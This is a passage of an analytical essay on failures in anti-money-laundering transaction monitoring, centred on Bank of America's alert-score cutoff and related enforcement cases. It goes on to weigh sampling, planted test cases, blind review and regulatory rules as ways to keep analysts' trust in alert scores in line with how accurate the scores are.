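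The new cutoff was expensive. UA.NEWS's *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) reports that the bank expected about 16,000 more investigations a month and needed 750 more staff, or roughly one investigation per new employee per working day. According to The Legal 500, the cutoff meant doubling the number of investigations.

Suppose each new employee costs $100,000 a year. The extra staff would cost $75 million a year, or about $390 per investigation. Keeping the old cutoff from April 2020 to December 2023 would have saved around $275 million, which is in line with FinCEN's finding that the bank probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

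If a miss costs $5,000, as in the earlier illustration, a $390 investigation is worth doing when the chance of finding something to report is above 7.8%. Groups with yields of 38 to 45% are well above that threshold. But those yields can't apply to everything the new cutoff brought in. At 38%, the additional investigations would produce about 6,100 SARs a month, so the bank would have found 8,900 in about six weeks. The review of old groups must have covered only a small selection of them, or most of them had a much lower yield. If the yield was much lower, correcting the weights might have recovered many of the missed reports for far less than 750 staff would cost.

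Another weakness of the 8,900 count is that it may include defensive reports. The bank judged these groups after years of ignoring similar ones, and while regulators were taking an interest, so it had a strong incentive to report doubtful cases.

The bank lowered its cutoff but did not promptly examine every alert above it. By 2024, it had 200,000 alerts with no assigned investigator, according to Crowley and Priamursky. One analyst would need about 33 years to review them at 20 minutes each. If a bank lowers its cutoff without hiring enough people, activity that was neglected below the cutoff can end up neglected in a queue, though there it is at least visible. In a December 2024 order, the OCC listed staffing among the bank's faults, along with internal audit, training, and transaction monitoring and its models. More than a year later, the OCC found that the bank was still failing to escalate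 alerts.

### The disputed 18 to 44% figure

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler published two different explanations of the OCC's 18 to 44% finding on the same day. Crowley and Priamursky, of the firm, write that between 2019 and 2023 this share of the suspicious activity captured by the system was never investigated. The firm's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) says the bank filed no SAR on this share of potentially suspicious activity, and attributes this to both the software and a shortage of investigators.

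If the system captured 1,000 items, the first claim means that nobody investigated between 180 and 440 of them. Some of those would have been innocent, so the number of missing reports would be lower than that. The second claim would hardly be a criticism if "potentially suspicious" had its usual meaning, because the 13 banks in FinCEN's estimate filed no SAR on 58% of their cases. It is serious only if the bank should have reported all of the activity. Because it is unclear which claim the OCC meant, quoting 44% as the share of suspicious activity that the bank missed would be a mistake.

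### Trust, cost and incentives

Bank of America's records don't show whether its managers trusted the cutoff or only found it convenient. Managers who keep a cutoff because they trust it can be expected to change it, or at least investigate, when they learn that it misses a lot. Those who keep it to save money already know that it misses cases and don't want to pay for more investigations, so the same news is unlikely to change what they do. Managers may also have personal or commercial incentives to leave things as they are, such as keeping a profitable customer or avoiding a difficult conversation with a regulator.

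The table sorts the failures in this case and three others by what went wrong. The explanations are inferences from what each bank knew and did.

| Failure | Examples | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A bank keeps a cutoff despite its test results | Bank of America's 20 points | Cost, with incentives to avoid bad news |
| A bank reuses a past clearance without review | Bank of America's released payments; a "Verified List" | Trust or cost in the first, incentives in the second |
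| A bank treats the absence of alerts as safety | Money orders at Bank of America; foreign-currency wires at UBS | Possibly trust at first, then cost or incentives |
| Analysts dismiss alerts under load | CommunityBank of Texas | Cost, through too few staff |

Trust can explain why Bank of America adopted a 20-point cutoff without much evidence, but it doesn't explain well why the bank kept it for more than three and a half years after the April 2020 results. In the plant simulation by Manzey and colleagues, information about misses was enough to make students check even when there was no alarm. Bank of America's managers had similar information and the authority to act on it, but they also faced a large bill for staff. This case suggests that information about misses isn't enough to change behavior when acting on it is expensive.

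Calling a loss of SARs "permissible" also implies that somebody expected to lose some. The Treasury said the bank knew for years that potentially suspicious activity was not reaching investigators (IBTimes UK, *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties*, 2026). It also accused the bank of putting revenue before compliance resources (IBTimes Australia, *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*). In its own statement, the bank emphasised the billions of dollars it has invested in technology and the thousands of employees it has assigned to fighting financial crime (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Hits Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine*, 2026). That may be true of the bank as a whole, but it doesn't explain why this cutoff stayed at 20.

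Saving money could have looked reasonable at the time, even with a penalty this large. Using the invented salaries above, the bank saved about $275 million. A $1.2 billion penalty outweighs that saving on average only if its probability is above 23%, and managers in 2021 may have thought a record fine was much less likely. This calculation leaves out the victims of the crimes and the bank's legal duty.

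Some people at the bank may still have trusted the Event Processor. The SEC concluded that Merrill "knew, suspected or had reason to suspect" that certain low-scoring groups would lead to SARs. A firm can have "reason to suspect" because of its own reports, even if no individual doubted the cutoff. "Willfully" in the SEC's order means only that a firm knew what it was doing. The legal findings therefore leave room for the possibility that a few managers knew about the problem while many employees assumed that specialists had chosen the cutoff carefully.

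### When one clearance releases later payments

Crowley and Priamursky describe a separate fault in Bank of America software that they don't name. If an analyst had cleared an alert as a false positive, the software automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. It was probably not the Event Processor, which grouped alerts and opened cases but is not described as holding payments. Releasing payments suggests a sanctions screening system, which compares the names on a payment with official lists before the money leaves, but this is unconfirmed. If it is right, this part of the case concerns name checks rather than money-laundering scores.

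The effect depends on what counts as a match. Suppose the software stops a payment to a man who shares a name with someone under sanctions, and the analyst clears it because their dates of birth differ. Releasing later payments to the same man at the same account is fairly safe, but releasing every payment with that name would eventually let one through to the sanctioned person. Even the narrower rule becomes unsafe if the government later sanctions the first man and the software still relies on the old clearance.

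Reusing a decision also removes the chance to correct it. Suppose analysts recognise 70% of bad payments. If five analysts each independently reviewed one of a criminal's five payments, all five payments would get through about once in 400 times. If clearing the first payment releases the other four, all five get through 30% of the time. Real reviews aren't independent, because a second analyst often reads the first one's notes, so the actual difference would be smaller. But an analyst who reads the notes can still notice that the customer's circumstances have changed.

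This failure could involve real trust, though in a colleague's decision rather than in a score. Cost could also easily explain it, because most cleared alerts are false and repeating the work seems wasteful. Crowley and Priamursky don't report that the bank had test results showing the releases were unsafe, so there is less evidence that anyone knowingly accepted the misses here than there is with the cutoff.

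Manatt's *BSA AML Failures Prove Costly* describes a case that more clearly involves incentives. A bank, apparently Rabobank's American subsidiary, kept a "Verified List" of customers and failed to investigate their transactions properly. The list grew from fewer than ten names in 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012 because managers told staff to "aggressively increase" it. According to the plea agreement, executives knew about the failures and tried to hide them from regulators during a 2012 examination. In 2018, the bank agreed to pay almost $369 million.

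Careful judgment could explain a list of ten well-known customers, but expanding it a hundredfold in three years because of an instruction more likely reflects a wish for less work. An analyst who arrived in 2012 would have had no easy way to know this and could reasonably have assumed that somebody had verified each name. As with the repeated test at Bank of America, one group's incentives could have led another group to misplace its trust.

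### When the system was not looking

A customer can have no alerts either because the software examined the transactions and found nothing unusual, or because it never examined them. An analyst who opens an empty alert history can't tell which is the case.

Bank of America's software did little to monitor negotiable instruments, such as checks and money orders, and the bank did not distinguish money orders from other negotiable instruments. High-risk customers deposited tens of billions of dollars in this form with almost no monitoring. Two online car-auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. FinCEN found about 220,000 suspicious groups among them, worth over $660 million in total. The average group was therefore worth about $3,000, or three money orders of roughly $970 each. Group totals were often just below $3,000, the amount at which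 a seller of money orders must identify the buyer. This pattern resembles the bakery's deposits, on a much larger scale.

The bank had signs that its software was missing a lot. For several years, more than a third of its investigations began with a subpoena, a police inquiry or another outside prompt. A police request doesn't always mean that the software failed, since the customer may already have alerts. But such a large share should have made managers doubt that customers without alerts were safe. The Legal 500 suggests that banks should treat a share like this as a warning that their coverage is deficient.

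Misplaced trust doesn't fully explain how the bank handled the auction businesses. In 2022, after more than 100 anti-money-laundering cases on one of them, compliance staff recommended closing its accounts because the bank couldn't understand where its money came from. The team that managed the relationship objected that it was "a large and valued client", and the bank kept the customer under a plan to reduce the risk. Many people had already looked at the customer by then, and better alerts would not have changed the bank's commercial reason not to act on what they found.

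UBS Financial Services, a US brokerage, also failed to monitor more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion, and FinCEN fined it $125 million, according to the law firm Troutman. UBS had less excuse than a bank surprised by a gap in its software. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, reports that UBS had agreed to improve this monitoring as part of a 2018 order, and that FinCEN found it had failed to make the changes. Its managers therefore could not have taken the absence of alerts as much evidence that these wires were legitimate. Employees who had never heard of the 2018 order could have, but neither law firm reports whether they did.

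### Alerts dismissed under load

The cases so far mostly concern activity that never reached an analyst. At CommunityBank of Texas, analysts did receive the alerts, but each had to review about 100 a day. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, FinCEN concluded that this volume led analysts to review the supporting documents inadequately.

An analyst with 100 alerts to review in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each, without breaks. At 20 minutes each, the alerts would take more than 33 hours. Even an analyst who trusted every alert completely would have had to rush, so workload is enough to explain poor reviews without any loss of trust. Cost is the simplest explanation, because the bank could have hired more analysts or improved its rules.

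Distrust could still have affected which alerts analysts reviewed least carefully. An analyst with eight hours for 100 alerts might reasonably spend three minutes on each alert from a rule that is nearly always wrong and ten on each from a better one. Low trust and a heavy workload may therefore do more harm together than either does alone, as seemed to happen when Manzey and colleagues gave their students an extra task.

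A regulator could separate the effects of distrust and workload by comparing alerts that carried the same risk and took analysts the same time to review, but came from rules with different reputations. If analysts missed more suspicious activity in alerts from rules they disliked, distrust would be part of the problem. If they missed the same share whatever the rule, workload would be a better explanation. FinCEN's finding, as LexBlog reports it, covers only the number of alerts and the quality of the reviews.

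Hurried closures are harder to find later than a backlog, because their recorded dispositions look like any others. Bank of America's 200,000 unassigned alerts were plainly unreviewed, so the OCC could count them. UBS's shortage of compliance staff before 2018 also produced a backlog of cases that FinCEN could identify.

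## Measures meant to bring trust back in line with performance

A bank's records show that an analyst closed an alert but not whether the analyst was right. To get staff to trust a score as much as its accuracy warrants, the bank therefore has to collect evidence that normal work doesn't produce. It can review alerts that the score suppressed, plant cases with known answers, have a second person decide without seeing the first decision, or tell analysts what later happened to a customer. Other industries have tested some of these measures, but no published trial seems to have tested whether any of them corrects AML analysts' trust.

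### Below-threshold testing

In below-threshold testing (bankers often call it below-the-line testing), a bank examines a random sample of suppressed alerts to estimate how many suspicious ones its cutoff misses. Managers can use the result to move the cutoff. The review also labels some suppressed alerts, which would otherwise have no labels. If the bank shares the result with its analysts, most of them will get the only direct evidence they ever see about low scores.

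A clean result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a bank reviews 300 randomly chosen alerts from a suppressed band of 100,000 and finds nothing to report. If a share *p* of the band is suspicious, the chance of drawing 300 innocent alerts is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The 95% upper limit on the share of suspicious alerts is therefore about 1%, so the band could still contain about 1,000 of them. When a sample of *n* alerts contains no suspicious ones, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

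| Alerts reviewed, none suspicious | 95% upper limit | Possible misses in 100,000 | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,950 | 33 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 990 | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 333 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 hours |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on what a miss costs. At the earlier figures of $50 per review and $5,000 per miss, reviewing saves money when more than 1% of the alerts are genuine, so a clean sample of 300 is just enough to justify suppressing the band. If a miss costs $50,000, the bank needs a limit of 0.1% and ten times as many reviews.

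The table assumes that reviewers recognise every suspicious alert. If they recognise only 70%, the limit for 300 alerts rises to 1.4%, or about 1,400 misses. Reviewers who know that a sample comes from below the cutoff may also expect to find nothing, so it is better to mix these alerts into the normal queue and hide their scores.

A bank that samples only the alerts just below the cutoff, where it expects to find most of the misses, learns nothing about the rest of the band. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 alerts are near the cutoff, and the bank reviews 150 of them and 150 of the other 90,000. If six of the first 150 are suspicious, there are probably about 400 misses near the cutoff. If none of the other 150 is suspicious, the upper limit on the miss rate there is about 2%, which allows nearly 1,800 misses. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the part of the band where the bank found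 nothing.

Random sampling works poorly for customers who have never triggered an alert. At the hypothetical bank, one in 4,900 of those customer-months is suspicious, so a random sample of 300 would include no suspicious ones 94% of the time. The bank would learn more by listing every customer the police asked about and checking which had no alerts.

Bank of America kept its cutoff despite its own test results. A bank can make it harder to disregard such results by deciding before each test on the sample size and what result would lead it to change the cutoff, and by keeping the results of every test, including any it repeats.

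### Planted cases with known answers

A planted case is a test alert that the bank puts in an analyst's normal queue. After the analyst decides, the software reveals that the alert was a test and gives the right answer. This gives the analyst the quick, certain feedback that real alerts lack. The bank also learns what share of suspicious alerts its analysts recognise, which it can't work out from their decisions on real alerts.

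A bank can also use planted cases to measure how far analysts follow a score. It could give the same fictional launderer a high score for some analysts and a low score for others. If 80% of analysts escalate the case when its score is high and 50% when it is low, the score must account for the difference, apart from chance, because the evidence is identical.

A convincing planted case is hard to make. If the invented customer is a bakery, an analyst who looks it up will find no website, reviews or shop at the listed address. The bank could disguise an old case instead, but somebody on the team may remember it. The bank also has to make sure that nobody files a real report about an invented customer.

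Planted cases give only an imprecise measure of one analyst's performance. An analyst who catches 14 of 20 has a detection rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88%. If ten analysts together catch 140 of 200, the interval is roughly 64 to 76%, as long as they don't differ much in skill. Planted cases are therefore better for judging a team, a rule or a score than for ranking individual analysts.

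Planted test alerts also change what analysts learn about real alerts. If four of every 100 real alerts are suspicious and the bank adds five suspicious test alerts, nearly 9% of the analysts' queue will be suspicious. This may keep analysts attentive, but anyone who forgets to subtract the tests will think the alert system is about twice as accurate as it is. The bank also has to exclude the tests from its SAR yield, which they would otherwise inflate.

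### What airports have learned

Airport security is the best-studied example. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat. If the threat was planted, a message appears saying it was a test. A message also appears if they miss a planted image. If they flag a bag with no planted image, staff search it as usual.

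One reason to plant images is the low-prevalence effect described earlier. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) tested several ways of reducing these misses, and most failed. Misses did fall when the search was interrupted by short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People then stayed more willing to report a target during long periods when targets were rare and they had no feedback.

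Those long periods resemble an AML analyst's normal work, so a short weekly session of practice cases might help more than a few fake cases scattered through the queue. It would also be easier to run, because the practice cases would not have to pass as real. But people in the experiment missed fewer targets because they became more willing to answer "yes", not because they got better at telling targets from harmless objects. Analysts who changed in the same way would also escalate more innocent customers.

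Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) examined whether airports could use planted images to assess individual screeners. They recommended combining results over a period long enough to give a large sample, and using a large library of images that represents the threats screeners need to find. With a small library, screeners can learn to recognise the test pictures rather than threats. Hofer and Schwaninger also warned that some images are much harder than others, depending on the angle of the object and what else is in the bag.

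There is less evidence that planted images improve detection in live work, partly because security agencies keep their detection rates secret. Good results on planted images also reveal little about how well the rest of a checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past US airport screening in 67 of 70 attempts, although US airports had used planted images for years. Some of those items were hidden on the testers' bodies, where a bag X-ray would not show them. A planted alert similarly tests the analyst's review but not whether the software would have raised the alert. To test the software, a bank would have to feed it fictional transactions.

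Airports have had trouble with the records too. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the Transportation Security Administration's data on planted images were incomplete, and that an outside contractor's covert tests had cast doubt on the results of tests run by airport staff.

### Blind second review

Many banks already check a sample of closed alerts. The checker usually reads the first analyst's notes, which makes the check faster but also makes it easier to agree with the first decision. In a blind second review, the second analyst sees the original evidence but not the first decision or the alert's score.

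Experts can change their minds when they know what somebody else concluded. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The examiners were led to believe that the prints came from a famous mistaken identification, and four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample was very small, but each examiner judged the same prints both times.

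In a larger test, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared blind and non-blind second readings of mammograms in Dutch breast screening. With blind reading, doctors detected a larger share of cancers but also recalled more women for further tests.

Two blind reviews can give a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. Suppose two analysts independently review the same 1,000 alerts. One reports 24 and the other 28, with 16 in common, and all of these reports are justified. The first analyst caught 16 of the second's 28, or 57%. If the first analyst catches 57% of all suspicious alerts, the total is

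24 × 28 / 16 = 42.

Together, the two analysts found 36, so both probably missed about six others. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and seeing how many of those they catch again.

The estimate is usually too low, because a well-disguised case is hard for both analysts. The estimate also fails if the review isn't blind. If the second analyst reads the first one's notes and agrees on 22 alerts instead of 16, the formula gives a total of about 31. The analysts would have found 30, so the bank would conclude they had missed almost nothing.

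### Returning outcomes to first-level analysts

The quickest feedback a bank can give Level 1 analysts is what Level 2 investigators did with the alerts they escalated. This feedback arrives within days or weeks and costs almost nothing, but it covers only escalated alerts. An analyst who closes 90 alerts and escalates ten may hear that six of the ten were unnecessary, and will hear nothing about the 90. The obvious lesson for the analyst is to escalate less. Banks that give this feedback should therefore also share the results of blind reviews of closed alerts, or the feedback will lead analysts to miss more suspicious activity.

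Feedback from law enforcement is slower and much rarer. If the hypothetical bank reported all 800 of its true alerts in a month, and 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry, it would hear back on 32 of them. US investigators can also send banks the names of suspects through FinCEN's section 314(a) process. If a name matches a customer who has no alerts, the match is worth showing to analysts who rely on the absence of alerts.

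Congress wanted the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 to bring more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule on what a bank's AML program must contain, would let banks decide whether to use such feedback. A bank that hears from law enforcement about a report "may incorporate that information" into its assessment of risk, but this wording does not require the bank to tell the analyst who wrote the report.

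Secrecy rules can also limit the feedback analysts receive. FinCEN notes that banks are generally prohibited from sharing suspicious activity reports (SARs) with staff outside the United States, with limited exceptions such as sharing with a foreign head office. A bank whose Level 1 analysts work abroad may therefore be unable to tell them which of their escalations led to SARs.

Even when analysts learn how a case turned out, they can draw the wrong lesson from it. If the police arrest a bakery's owner two years after an analyst closed an alert about the business, the closure may still have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The bank could show analysts the file as it was on the day of the decision and ask what, if anything, should have raised suspicion.

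### Measuring trust from the logs

Most banks that use scores can easily calculate how often analysts agree with them, but that rate is a poor measure of trust. In an invented example, a program recommends closing low-scoring alerts and escalating high-scoring ones. The bank has had a panel review 1,000 alerts blind to establish the right answers, and two analysts work through the same alerts.

| Recommendation | Alerts | Analyst A followed it | Analyst B followed it |
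|---|---|---|---|
| Low score: close, and this is right | 882 | 873 (99%) | 882 (100%) |
| Low score: close, but this is wrong | 18 | 6 (33%) | 18 (100%) |
| High score: escalate, and this is right | 40 | 36 (90%) | 20 (50%) |
| High score: escalate, but this is wrong | 60 | 15 (25%) | 10 (17%) |
| All | 1,000 | 930 (93%) | 930 (93%) |

Both analysts follow the program 93% of the time, but A catches 48 of the 58 suspicious alerts and B catches only 20. B never questions a low score and dismisses most high ones, as theory predicts for people who see many false alarms and no misses. The analysts' overall accuracy is still similar, at 96.6% for A and 95.2% for B, because most alerts are innocent.

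The row for alerts that the program wrongly recommends closing matters most for over-trust. It is also the hardest to fill, since the panel had to review 900 low-scoring alerts to find 18 such cases. Planting cases with misleadingly low scores can supply more of them with less effort, but real cases are still necessary because analysts may treat planted ones differently.

A bank also can't tell from agreement alone whether the score influenced anyone. Analyst A might have closed the same 873 alerts without seeing it. The bank could ask analysts for a provisional decision before showing them the score, as in some of the experiments with AI advice, to see how often they change their minds and in which direction. Or it could hide the score on a random tenth of alerts and compare those decisions with the rest.

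None of these measures captures trust as an attitude. To measure that, the bank can ask analysts what share of alerts in each score band they think are suspicious, including the band that nobody reviews, and compare their answers with its own estimates. An analyst who answers "none" for a band where sampling found one in 200 trusts low scores too much. An analyst who closes the same alerts but answers "one in 200" may just be short of time.

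### What US rules ask for

FinCEN issued its program proposal in April 2026, and comments closed on June 9. According to the accounting and consulting firm BDO (2026), FinCEN had set no target date for a final rule as of August, and banks would have about 12 months to comply once it was issued. The rule was still a proposal on September 10, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for it.

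FinCEN would separate a bank's duty to establish a program (design it properly) from its duty to maintain it (carry it out "in all material respects"). If a bank has designed its program properly, regulators could take serious action under the program rule only over a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction.

This protection does not extend to a bank that ignores its own tests. FinCEN gives the example of a bank that finds through testing that a new type of customer is high-risk but keeps treating those customers as low-risk. FinCEN counts this as a fault in the program's design, so the higher threshold for action doesn't apply. Its examples of failures in carrying out a program include consistently ignored warnings and monitoring systems that fail to capture material volumes or types of transactions, and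 both would fit Bank of America.

The proposal keeps the existing requirement for independent testing. The testers may be employees, but they can't be involved in the work they test, and people who report to the head of the AML program would generally not qualify. That would make it harder for managers to have a test repeated until they get the result they want. FinCEN lets banks choose their own methods, so a bank could comply without planting any test cases. FinCEN did ask banks to describe any feedback loop between their monitoring and their risk assessment, including how long it takes to act on a new finding.

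Guidance on models is even less binding. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April 2026, recommends comparing a model's output with real-world outcomes and monitoring the model after launch, even if the bank bought it from a vendor. It also notes that an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it. Regulators won't criticise banks merely for not following the guidance, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

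The guidance also leaves out much of the software that AML analysts use. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, which could include Bank of America's points system, as well as generative AI and AI agents, such as the FIS agent. It does cover statistical alert scores like Feedzai's. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, withdrew a 2021 statement about applying the older guidance to AML systems. It also said that regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. FinCEN shares some of the banks' concern that model-risk guidance is burdensome and poorly suited to AML models.

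### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since even the forcing designs described earlier reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

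The article probably doesn't apply to most AML alert systems, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include a bank's own transaction monitoring. The list does include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and some systems used by police or on their behalf. A bank that monitors customers to meet its own legal duty is not normally acting for the police. Under the Act's preamble, the administrative work of financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive banks' reports, also falls outside the law-enforcement category. A bank that reused an AML score to decide who gets a loan could bring that score within the high-risk rules. The high-risk rules did not yet apply in late 2026.

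The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation is more directly relevant. From July 2027, banks may use AI in decisions such as whether to refuse a customer, but only with "meaningful human intervention". If a bank had to prove that its analysts' involvement was meaningful, the second row of the table above would be more persuasive evidence than an overall override rate.

### Cost, gaming and the fear of finding misses

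The usual objection to these tests is that they take time analysts could spend on real alerts. Below-threshold testing takes little time compared with what suppression saves. In the earlier illustration, a model suppressed about 16,000 alerts a month, which would have taken more than 5,300 hours to review. Reviewing a sample of 300 takes 100 hours, or about 2% of that. Blind review doubles the work on each alert, so a bank would have time to do it only for a sample. Testing is harder for small banks, because a smaller band of suppressed alerts needs almost as large a sample to get the same limit. A bank that suppresses 1,000 alerts a month would have to review more than a quarter of them to get a limit of about 1%.

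People can also game every one of these measures. Analysts can warn each other about planted cases, and managers can pick an easy sample. Planting cases unannounced and having someone independent choose the sample help against these problems. If managers set a target for overrides, analysts can meet it by overriding recommendations at random, so a bank should not set one. Keeping the results out of individual performance reviews, at least at first, also helps. An analyst who could lose a bonus over a planted case has a strong incentive to learn to spot them, and may escalate anything that looks like one.

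The most serious objection to testing for missed suspicious activity is that a bank will find some, and regulators may then punish it for what it found. A bank that never tests has no record of misses for an examiner to read. The Bank of America and Merrill cases could easily strengthen this fear, because the banks' own tests were used as evidence against them.

FinCEN's proposal would partly address the problem. Isolated misses would not lead to serious action under the program rule, and FinCEN promises that responsible experiments with new technology will not by themselves increase a bank's risk of such action. FinCEN would also count effective use of AI in a bank's favor. Bank regulators acting on FinCEN's behalf would have to give it 30 days' notice before taking significant action, which might restrain an examiner inclined to overreact to a few misses.

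But the protection applies only to banks, so it would not cover a brokerage like Merrill. It also covers only actions based on the program rule, while the SEC fined Merrill for failing to file particular reports, which is a separate duty. BDO reports that the Federal Reserve's own proposal, made in July 2026, omits the requirement to consult FinCEN first.

A bank can reduce the danger by acting on what it finds. Suppose it finds two suspicious alerts in a sample of 300. It has to report those two, and it can estimate that the band of 100,000 contains about 670 more. It then has reason to look for what the two have in common and search the band for it, but little reason to suspect any particular customer among the rest. The sample's yield of 0.7% is far below the 38% or more in the groups that Bank of America left alone. Regulators have not published a threshold between these figures at which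 a bank must investigate the whole band. Until they do, cautious lawyers may well advise banks to test less than they should.
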